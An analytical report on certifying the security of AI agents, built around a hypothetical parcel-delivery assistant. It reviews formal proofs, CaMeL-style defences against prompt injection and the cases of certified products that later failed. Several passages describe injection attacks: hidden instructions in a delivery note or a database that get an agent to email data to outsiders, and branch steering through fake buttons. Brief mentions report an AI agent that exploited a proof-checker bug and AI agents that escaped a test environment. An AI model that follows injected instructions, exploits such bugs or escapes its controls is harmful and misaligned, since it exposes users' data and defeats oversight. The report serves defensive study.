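One common method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range that each number in the network can take. If an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The ranges soon become too wide because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. For x − x, which is always 0, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the final ranges may overlap so much that the method can't rule out a change in the network's answer even when none is possible.

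Exact methods avoid this by examining separate cases. A typical unit in a simple network passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, which gives two cases. With 100 such units, there can be up to 2^100 combinations. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes). Even those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn.

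The methods have since improved and now handle more kinds of network. The VNN-COMP competition compares their success rates and running times on standard hardware. But in 2025, Cullen and colleagues still considered methods that pass bounds through a network too demanding in time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, and commercial language models involve both.

For language models, it is also hard to specify a useful property to prove. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits. But a guarantee that Parcel Helper's reply stays the same after any three-word edit would help little against an attacker who can write an entirely new message.

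### Designs that limit injected instructions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes the approach of the HACMS quadcopter. It doesn't try to prove that a language model will resist prompt injection, but limits what the agent can do if the model is fooled. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

- The privileged model reads only the user's request and other trusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
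- The quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails, and extracts or summarises information. It can't use tools.
- The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against security policies before each use of a tool.

Suppose a customer asks Parcel Helper to summarise a delivery note and email them the result. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: fetch the note, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the summary to the customer. If the note contains a hidden instruction to email every address to a thief, the instruction can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never sees the note. But it can still make the summary false. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the note, the attacker could change that too, unless a policy required the recipient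 to come from a trusted source.

The guarantee reduces how many tasks an agent completes. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. But the specimen certificate's security claim concerns customers who type attacks into the chat, and these customers are the agent's users. Separating the two models doesn't stop a customer from getting someone else's address by asking for it. Only the labels and policies could prevent this, for example if each address carried a label that let only its owner read it.

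The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but pasted it into its instructions to the third agent. The third agent treated those instructions as its user's and sent the email.

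Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The last two attack rates are so close that a laboratory could easily have passed the system with CaMeL on each agent, despite its known flaw. Only an analysis of the design explains why that system is unsafe. The researchers ran these tests without data policies, so the guarantee covers which tools the agents use but not what the attacker can put into the data.

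Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen face a further problem, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. Such an agent's plan needs alternatives, such as "if a login page appears, enter the password". An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can use a fake button to lead the agent into a dangerous step already in it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which restricts both the steps and the data they use. COBRA can enforce these limits only on actions that pass through the two kinds of connection it supports. With two of the models tested, the protected agent also performed worse than an ordinary one.

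Other successors try to prove more about the plan or the design. Nikolaou and colleagues check every path through a plan before the agent runs it. A policy might require that an agent never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject a safe plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that, in a formal language for describing agents, restricted information can't affect unrestricted results, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof applies to a real agent only if the agent matches its formal description.

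### Proof-carrying certificates for language-model pipelines

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) revives the idea of attaching a proof to untrusted output. Koomullil, who works for a company called Ascendr, proposes using the proof checker Lean to verify calculations on a model's answer, such as how much of it the retrieved documents support, but doesn't try to prove that the answer is true. Language models still break the answer into claims and judge whether each document supports or contradicts them, and the certificate lists these judgements as assumptions.

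Before accepting a certificate, a reader checks that Lean accepts the proof and that the proof relies only on three standard axioms and the assumptions that the certificate names. The second check matters because Lean lets authors mark a gap in an unfinished proof with a placeholder, which someone could otherwise use to "prove" anything.

For agents, the model only proposes actions. A small verified program then checks whether conditions written in advance hold, and blocks the action if they don't. In a test on a simulated file system, this blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but Koomullil had set a target of 95% before the test. It blocked no legitimate destructive actions. A third of the unsafe actions went through even though the proofs were valid, because the conditions didn't forbid them. The developer could see from the log which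 conditions were missing and add them.

Koomullil also proposes combining these certificates into a single record for each answer, which would show whether the answer is fully certified, partly certified or withheld. So far this record exists only as a specification.

### Where risk remains after a proof

According to Kang and Kim, a proof of safety depends on the checker, the underlying mathematics, the definitions in the specification, and the match between the formal model and the deployed system. Any of these can fail while the proof still appears valid.

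The checker is a program and may have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several errors that could have let it accept a false proof. AI systems helped find these errors, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two working "proofs" of a contradiction. Koomullil's software used a version of Lean that predates the fixes, so it would be wise to recheck its certificates with a newer version. A second, independently written checker would reduce the risk further.

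The underlying mathematics is a smaller worry. If its axioms contradicted each other, one could prove anything from them, and no consistent system of the kind used here can prove its own consistency. But every proof in the system relies on the same axioms, and mathematicians have studied such axioms for about a century.

The examples in this section mostly failed in the other two places. Koomullil's conditions didn't fully define an unsafe action, and a small distance between pictures is a poor definition of an attack that nobody would notice. In the three-agent experiment, each agent's guarantee assumed that its instructions came from a trusted user, which was false in the combined system. CompCert's front end lay outside the proof, and its processor model differed from the real processor. Spectre belongs in both places, because neither seL4's specification nor its hardware model included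 timing.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had a similar cause. The testers had treated the package service as only a way to fetch software, but the deployed version could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' model of the service would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

Randomised smoothing doesn't quite fit their list because it also has a small, known chance of a sampling error. A certificate based on it should state that chance alongside the radius.

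A proof-based certificate for Parcel Helper's lookup tool might read:

> For every database and every request, the lookup function with this hash returns only orders whose customer number matches the one from the login service. The published proof passes two independent checkers. It assumes that the login service and the database contain the right customer numbers, that no other tool can read the orders, and that the processor runs the code correctly.

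Testers should then concentrate on the assumptions, for example by trying to log in as someone else. If the company changes the lookup function, it can run the proof again before release. Fisher and colleagues note that automation makes this possible and shows which parts of a proof need repair. Editing the system prompt or replacing the language model wouldn't affect the proof, which covers every request. But adding a second tool that could read the orders would break one of the assumptions, and both checkers would still accept the proof.

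## How security certificates have performed for conventional products

Vendors have been certifying firewalls, smart cards and payment terminals for decades, so researchers can compare the certificates with how the products later performed. Evaluations find flaws before products go on sale. But certified products have also failed in ways that certification should have ruled out, and in several cases outsiders found the flaw with very little equipment.

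### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor first writes a document called the security target. This document describes the product, specifies which part the laboratory will evaluate, and lists the security requirements for that part. For common types of product, the vendor can take the requirements from a published template called a protection profile.

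An accredited laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's instructions. It then runs tests, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a technical report. A national scheme reviews this work and issues the certificate, which more than 30 countries recognise. According to Patel, the process usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Many national schemes grade evaluations by Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7. A higher level requires more evidence from the vendor and closer scrutiny by the laboratory. The US scheme has dropped these levels and instead holds every product in a category to the same protection profile.

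The public can read the security target and a certification report, which summarises the results. The laboratory's technical report stays confidential. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs* that outsiders can't repeat the evaluation because they don't know what steps the laboratory took or which tools it used.

Patel describes the certificate as only a test claim, limited to the version, configuration and boundary that the laboratory examined. The depth of testing also varies within a single evaluation, and the certificate does not show this variation. For example, a laboratory can easily test how a device answers connections, because the laboratory's own computer starts them. Testing how the device starts connections is harder, and Patel writes that it tends to get less coverage.

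### Limited attacks and ageing certificates

Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes. Seven result from decisions that vendors could make differently, such as where to draw the boundary of the evaluation. The other two result from the way certification works.

An evaluation against a protection profile requires only a limited search for vulnerabilities. The laboratory must search public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then test whether they do. It assumes an attacker with little time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, whereas buyers may imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. The laboratory also searches by name, so it can't look up the flaws in an outdated software library that the vendor hasn't disclosed. Laboratories may go further, but no rule can specify how to find an unknown flaw.

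The other is that the product can change after the certificate is issued. Besides the patch dilemma described earlier, Patel points to changes that customers make. An administrator might allow an old encryption method so that an old machine can connect, or forget to turn off a troubleshooting setting. The product then no longer matches the certified configuration, and nobody gets a warning. Patel suggests a command, which some vendors already provide, that reports whether the product is still in that configuration.

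Patel's study is qualitative and doesn't estimate how common these failures are. It combines public documents with his experience at one US-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021. He says vulnerability analysis is the area furthest from his hands-on work, so his account of it relies mainly on published cases.

### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, is secure only if nobody can work out two large secret prime numbers from their product, which is public. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that a software library on Infineon chips chose these primes badly, a flaw that became known as ROCA. Devices that used the library had Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5 with additional requirements.

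Every prime from the library had the form

> p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is fixed as the product of the first several primes, so only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together supply only 99 bits of randomness. This cuts the number of possible primes from about 2^256 to 2^99.

The formula also creates a detectable pattern in the public key. Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power, so N = p × q also leaves one of those 12 remainders. Anyone can check this without knowing p or q. In this small example, an ordinary key would match by chance one time in four. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about one in 2^154.

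An attacker can guess part of *a* in the formula and then use a known algebraic method to recover the rest of the prime. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a key on rented Amazon computers would cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,305 for a 2,048-bit key, and half as much on average. With the private key, the attacker could forge its owner's signature.

The researchers checked the identity-card keys of 130,152 randomly chosen Estonian citizens and found that 55% were vulnerable. They estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices worldwide. Many chips stored the library in read-only memory, so owners couldn't install a repaired version.

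The laboratories' analysis missed the flaw. The scope of the evaluation doesn't explain this failure, because certificates for some of the chips named the RSA library as an optional part of the product. The attacker model doesn't explain it either, since Patel notes that evaluations at this level claimed resistance to highly capable attackers.

The certification laboratories were at a disadvantage because, according to Nemec and colleagues, the library came only as compiled code, even for certification. But the researchers had neither the source code nor the compiled code, and worked out the formula from keys that the chips had generated. A laboratory could have collected the same keys, although it would have needed some reason to study their remainders.

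An earlier warning came in 2013, when Bernstein et al. reported recovering 184 private keys generated by government-issued smart cards, which the manufacturer advertised as having passed stringent certifications. Unlike the flaw in Infineon's library, the flaw in those cards was in their random-number generators, but outsiders could also detect it from the keys. Infineon's library dates from 2012 or earlier, so the warning came too late for its first evaluations but not for later ones.

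### The paperclip attack on payment terminals

When customers pay by card in a shop, they type their PIN into a terminal. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two terminal models that were widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each.

Both terminals had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions. Either defeating its tamper detection had to cost over $25,000, or inserting a device to steal PINs had to cost over $25,000, take more than ten hours, or trigger detection.

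The Ingenico terminal had a switch that reacted if someone opened the case, and a fine wire mesh to detect drilling. But users could open a compartment at the back, meant for optional cards. Through a hole in the compartment's wall, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip onto a contact that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal. The data was unencrypted and included the PIN and everything needed to copy the card's magnetic strip. The paperclip left no visible marks and didn't trigger the alarm. On the Dione terminal, the researchers drilled a small hole and inserted a needle. With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. The researchers later repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for BBC television.

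The Ingenico terminal had also passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but it had no Common Criteria certificate. Writers often still cite the case as a failure of Common Criteria certification. When Drimer and colleagues asked GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, they learned that a laboratory had only "evaluated" the terminal. No national scheme had reviewed the work. APACS had approved the terminal itself, based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ objected to false claims of certification, but not to the phrase "Common Criteria Evaluated".

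The scope and the attacker model were again adequate as written. The APACS requirements specified that the terminal must resist the addition of a PIN-tapping device, and Visa's conditions covered the same attack. The evaluators either missed the attack or badly overestimated its cost.

Drimer and colleagues also suspect the requirement was unrealistic. They describe a thin circuit that a thief could slide into the card slot to read the same data without opening the terminal, although they hadn't built one. If that works, perhaps no cheap terminal could have passed a properly conducted test. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods, and it kept the terminals in use.

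### Later vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how certified products perform in general, which two famous failures don't show. They collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and used software to compare product names, vendors and version numbers with the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

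The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%, but the true share is unknown. The software could match only 684 certificates to any entry in the database, so it may have missed flaws in the rest. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that figure is biased upward because products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public. Some vendors may have fixed them in the certified version, but the public documents usually don't record whether they did.

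Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products with a higher EAL had fewer vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too close to zero to count as evidence of a relationship. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of the vulnerabilities was −0.28. Some individual requirements, including those for vulnerability analysis and test coverage, correlated slightly more strongly with severity.

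Products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws, but not fewer. The study describes the link with severity as strong, though a correlation of −0.28 is modest by most standards. It also doesn't show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Products with a high EAL may be simpler, or researchers may examine them less often.

The analysis also leaves out smart cards, because their manufacturers rarely report flaws to this database. The software found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smart cards, one of which was ROCA. The results therefore give little information about the kind of product in which certification failed most visibly.

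The documents also show that a problem can be missed or dismissed because it falls outside the boundary of the evaluation. The security target for one certified network camera treated the local network as trusted, so the laboratory probably never tested attacks from that network. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates (documents that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product) for products with known vulnerabilities. One covered a fix for three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several others dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons given only in an unpublished report.

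### Payment-card scanners and a deliberately vulnerable shop

Security tests are usually hard to judge because nobody knows which flaws they missed. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) avoids this problem with BuggyCart, an online shop in which the researchers could switch known vulnerabilities on and off. They used it to test six scanning services that check whether shops comply with the card industry's security standard. The services cost $250 to $2,995 a year.

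Five of the six services didn't follow the industry's own scanning guidelines. Most were willing to certify websites with serious faults in their encryption or server settings. The standard already covered these flaws, but the services failed to enforce it. Finding them required no new mathematics, unlike in the ROCA case.

This is the planted-weakness check that Kaur recommends for AI tests. The results show that a customer who sees a pass from one of these services can't assume that the required checks took place. Six services are too few to estimate how the whole industry performs, and a test shop can't show how many real shops have the same faults.

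### Websites with a trust seal

A certificate can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* studied TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display a seal. Edelman looked up the ratings of more than 500,000 popular websites on SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

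Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains more, especially if users have seen the same seal on many honest sites. Dubious sites therefore have the strongest reason to apply, and unless the issuer checks applicants carefully enough to reject them, the seal becomes a sign that a site is less trustworthy. In the 2009 version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

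TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because a site may improve and still be worse than the average site that never applied. TRUSTe's standards concerned the use of personal information, while SiteAdvisor rated the sites themselves, so a site could meet TRUSTe's standards and still get a poor SiteAdvisor rating. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

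Given this result, a user who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Still, nearly 95% of certified sites weren't marked as untrustworthy.

### Flaws that evaluations catch

Studies of this kind tend to underestimate the benefits of certification. If a laboratory finds a flaw and the vendor repairs it before the product goes on sale, the flaw may never appear in a public database.

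Patel gives examples of problems that laboratories catch. A vendor claims that a device supports twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator finds nine. Another device accepts an outdated protocol that it should reject, or trusts a digital certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken. The vendor can then repair the product or correct the claim. Correcting the claim leaves the product unchanged, but it at least gives buyers an accurate description.

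Patel writes that even the limited vulnerability search reliably catches known flaws inherited from other companies' software if the vendor provides a full list of components. Certification also gives vendors a reason to look for such flaws before the laboratory does. But these studies did not measure how many flaws evaluations removed, so it is hard to say whether the benefit justifies the cost.

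Comparing certified with uncertified organisations wouldn't show whether certification improves security, because organisations choose whether to apply. Cyber Essentials, for example, is a British government-backed scheme that certifies organisations for basic security measures. If certified firms made fewer insurance claims than others, the measures might be the reason, or firms that care about security may be both more likely to apply and less likely to suffer an attack. The second explanation would make the certificate look more effective than it is, whereas at TRUSTe the choice to apply seems to have had the opposite effect. A fairer comparison would follow similar firms from before they applied, or offer certification to a randomly chosen group.

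### Who pays the tester

In most of these schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues argue that vendors will choose the one that charges least and gives them the easiest time. Laboratories competing for the work then have a reason to be lenient. A laboratory can be lenient without falsifying anything, because the search for unknown flaws has no fixed end and the laboratory can stop early.

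Security evaluation began under a different arrangement. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most banking certification standards to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense about protecting classified information. A defence ministry that commissions a test of its own system suffers if the test is poor. With payment terminals, the manufacturer paid for the evaluation, the shop chose from a list the banks had approved, and the cardholder's money was at risk. The banks often blamed cardholders for the resulting fraud. Drimer and colleagues found that both terminals protected the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well but left customers' card details and PINs exposed.

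National schemes are supposed to prevent lenient testing by licensing the laboratories and reviewing their work. But according to Drimer and colleagues, as of 2008 the authorities appeared never to have withdrawn a laboratory's licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. The issuer may have the same conflict of interest. Edelman notes that an issuer is unlikely to have strict rules if it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

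The argument about incentives is persuasive, but these studies don't compare vendor-paid laboratories with independent ones. An independent laboratory might also have missed the ROCA vulnerability, because finding it took an unusual analysis. The scanner results are easier to blame on incentives, since a shop that wants a pass has little reason to pay for a stricter scan.

Drimer and colleagues suggest that certificates for equipment the public has to rely on should come with a reward for anyone who finds a vulnerability, such as $10,000 at EAL 3 and $100,000 at EAL 4. Such a reward for Parcel Helper would go further than the prize for hired testers proposed earlier, because anyone could claim it. If the laboratory had to pay part of the reward, lenient testing would cost it money. The reward would also give outsiders a reason to look for vulnerabilities. Manufacturers had offered more than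 200 types of payment terminal for sale in Europe by the time Drimer and colleagues published the first evaluation that the public could read.

### What public verification would have exposed

Trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a test ran as stated. Publishing the tests and results also lets outsiders judge whether the test was good. Verifying the run and publishing the tests would have helped in different cases.

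| Case | Would proof that the test ran have exposed it? | Would publishing the tests and results have exposed it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROCA | No, if the laboratory ran its planned tests | Perhaps, if the laboratory had published a large sample of generated keys |
| Payment terminals | Only if the laboratory skipped a planned test | Probably, if the report showed that nobody had examined the compartment |
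| Payment-card scanners | Yes, if the proof had to cover every check that the guidelines require | Yes, because others could scan the same shop and compare |
| Network camera | No | The assumption was already public, but buyers had to find it |
| Trust seals | No, if the checks were too weak | Partly, because users could have seen how little the issuer checked |
| Drift after certification | No | No, unless customers can also check the product they are running |

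Proof of execution helps only where someone failed to do the promised work, and the scanners are the clearest example. Publication would have helped in more of these cases, but only if someone competent read the documents. It was not enough for the camera, whose security target was available to anyone.

Public documents were also useful after ROCA was disclosed. In June 2017, an Austrian health-care provider warned all EU members about two affected smart-card products. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, so the Estonian government did not realise from the warning that they were affected. It found out only in September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with these cards.

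Janovsky and colleagues later showed how an expert could have found the connection earlier. The certificates of the two Austrian products referred to the certificates of the chips inside them, and the chip certificates listed the version of the RSA library. Searching for other chips with the same library, and then for products using those chips, led to the Estonian card. Their software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

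AI agents often share components in the same way, because many companies build on the same few models. If Parcel Helper's certificate linked to a public manifest, its customers could learn within hours that a newly discovered attack on the underlying model might affect them, even if the company never told them.

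## What current AI certification schemes certify

By November 2026, the company behind Parcel Helper could apply for several real certificates. Most cover how a company manages or protects its AI, and few require anyone to attack the agent. Some governments have also introduced assessments, which can end in a certificate or only a report.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses it | Does anyone attack the system? | Result and validity | What outsiders can check |
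| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | How a company manages AI | An accredited certification body | Not as part of the audit | Certificate for three years, with yearly audits | Whether the certificate is current |
| AI security certification from HITRUST, a US certification body | The security measures around a deployed AI system | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | One requirement concerns tests such as red teaming | Certificate for one or two years | The list of requirements, but not the system's scores |
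| AIUC-1, from a US start-up that also sells insurance | An AI agent and the measures around it | An outside auditor checks the measures; the start-up runs the attacks | Yes, at least every three months | Certificate for 12 months | The standard, and a registry entry for some agents |
| British Standards Institution (BSI), language-model performance | A finished application | BSI | No, the tests measure the quality of its answers | Report | Only what the customer publishes |
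| BSI, AI risk management | How a company handles the risks of one product | BSI | Not a stated part | Certificate, report and mark | The certificate and mark |
| EU AI Act, for some biometric systems | The system and its provider's quality management | An authorised assessment body | The body runs its own tests if the provider's are inadequate | Certificate for up to four years | A copy of the certificate, except for police and border uses |
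| Guidelines from Cert-In, India's cybersecurity agency | AI systems in India, in four risk tiers | The company itself for low-risk systems; approved auditors for the rest | Yes, every year for critical systems | Audit only | Only what the company publishes |
| ACAP | AI agents that carry out security tests | ACAP | Yes, with hostile instructions in the systems the agent tests | Signed token for one year | The signature and the expiry date |

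### Certificates for management and security measures

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in which auditors first review the documents and design of the company's management system, then examine how well it works in practice. Neither stage requires them to send Parcel Helper a hostile message. The company could replace the model, the system prompt and every tool the day after the audit and keep its certificate, provided it followed its own procedures for making changes.

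The advantage of this certificate is that someone also supervises the issuer. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems, with rules on competence, impartiality and conflicts of interest. BSI, one of these bodies, has a public directory that shows whether a certificate is current, suspended or "withdrawn in the last month". Someone who looks three months after a withdrawal may therefore find no record of it, whereas a transparency log would keep the record permanently.

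HITRUST looks more closely at the system itself. Its specification contains up to 44 security requirements, which address 13 threats, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. A system built on a generative model has to meet 41 of them, and three more apply if the company trained it on confidential data or retrieves such data into its prompts. Parcel Helper would therefore probably have to meet all 44. Most require the company to have taken a particular measure, such as filtering inputs, limiting the model's permissions or logging its actions.

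A company can reuse results from its AI supplier's HITRUST assessment for 25 of the 44 requirements, in whole or in part. This makes sense if the company rents its model and can't inspect it, but its customers then depend on an assessment of a different organisation. For the two-year certificate, each group of requirements must average at least 62 out of 100, according to an FAQ from HITRUST (2024). Good scores elsewhere in the group can therefore make up for a weak input filter.

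HITRUST makes conflicting claims about what its certification shows. The specification recommends "Risk management, not absolute security" and leaves the remaining risk to insurance. But HITRUST's product page *Robust AI System Security Assurance* claims that the certification "proves AI systems are secure in practice". Neither an assessment of security measures nor 3,000 failed attacks can prove that. The page also reports that 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments had no breach. That figure isn't specific to AI, and careful companies may be more likely both to apply for certification and to avoid breaches.

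Buyers should also check which HITRUST document a supplier has. HITRUST sells a separate AI risk management assessment with 51 controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance points out that this assessment doesn't lead to a certificate.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly attacks

AIUC-1 comes closest to the specimen, because its issuer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), attacks the agent before certifying it and repeats the tests afterwards. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors assess the company's security measures and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

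Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says that auditors must examine the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the process takes about 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the agent is retested at least every three months.

AIUC uses unauthorised refunds, which the specimen certificate's issuer ignored, as an example of a failure to test for. The company should give the agent a list of approved tools, limit the size or rate of payments, and record every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or read restricted data. This is more useful than testing the model alone because it also tests the permissions around the model.

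AIUC writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety and ordinarily shows only that a system met specified criteria. It also advises banks to reassess an agent after changes to its model, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory or the threats it faces. Quarterly tests are a weaker safeguard because a new tool could go untested for up to three months.

Customers of a certified company still have to find out what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for these details and for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He adds that documents alone may be enough to meet some controls, such as those on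 harm to society.

A member of the public can check much less. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 entry for a sales-coaching product. Such an entry helps expose a company that invents a certificate, but the public can't use it to repeat the attacks or to confirm that the product on sale is the one AIUC tested.

### The conflict of interest in AIUC-1

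AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and received inflated ratings.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, explains that AIUC also helps customers fix gaps before it tests them, which Zeltser doesn't mention. AIUC may therefore end up testing its own advice. Schellman acts only as an assessor.

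According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC also says the price and availability of its insurance depend on the audit results. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance and standards belong together.

The laboratories that evaluated the payment terminals lost nothing when the terminals failed, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for compulsory liability insurance.

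However, the reply works only if AIUC bears the losses. Some firms that sell insurance earn a commission on each policy while a separate insurer pays the claims. Such a firm could gain from certifying more agents even if some of them failed, so buyers should ask AIUC who pays the claims.

Even an insurer that carried all the risk would have a different aim from the reader of a certificate. The insurer can profit from an agent that sometimes leaks, as long as premiums exceed claims. It also pays only when someone notices a loss and makes a claim, and a customer whose address leaks from Parcel Helper may never learn where the thief got it.

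AIUC could address the objection by publishing data on insurance claims. It could also commit in advance to a refutable statement of the kind Herley recommends, such as that certified agents cause smaller insured losses than similar uncertified ones. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

### BSI's three schemes

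BSI already audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and, as it explains, checks the operational controls for AIUC-1. On 14 October 2026, BSI announced three AI assurance schemes, which Biometric Update describes in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The first scheme covers high-risk biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or detect emotions, and follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act. A system that passes the assessment is meant to receive the certificate that the Act requires. But BSI doesn't yet have the official status to issue it, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare.

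The second tests finished applications, including chatbots, with their own prompts, data and filters. BSI can measure whether the answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language, and it gives its client an evaluation of the results. A security claim should also cover the finished application, but these measurements aren't enough to support one, because an agent can answer ordinary customers perfectly and still give an attacker someone's address.

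The third examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, using guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. The other scheme that already gives buyers a finished result tests the product, but it produces a report rather than a certificate.

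### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has security rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Parcel Helper probably wouldn't be high-risk, but it could become so if the company had it analyse callers' voices for anger, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against data poisoning, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how many may succeed or how skilled the attackers should be, so someone has to turn its requirements into tests.

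Article 43 determines who checks the result. For most listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. No outsider tests the system, and nobody issues a certificate. A provider of biometric systems can do the same if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards whose references the Commission has published for this purpose) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to make such assessments.

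The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning, changes the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

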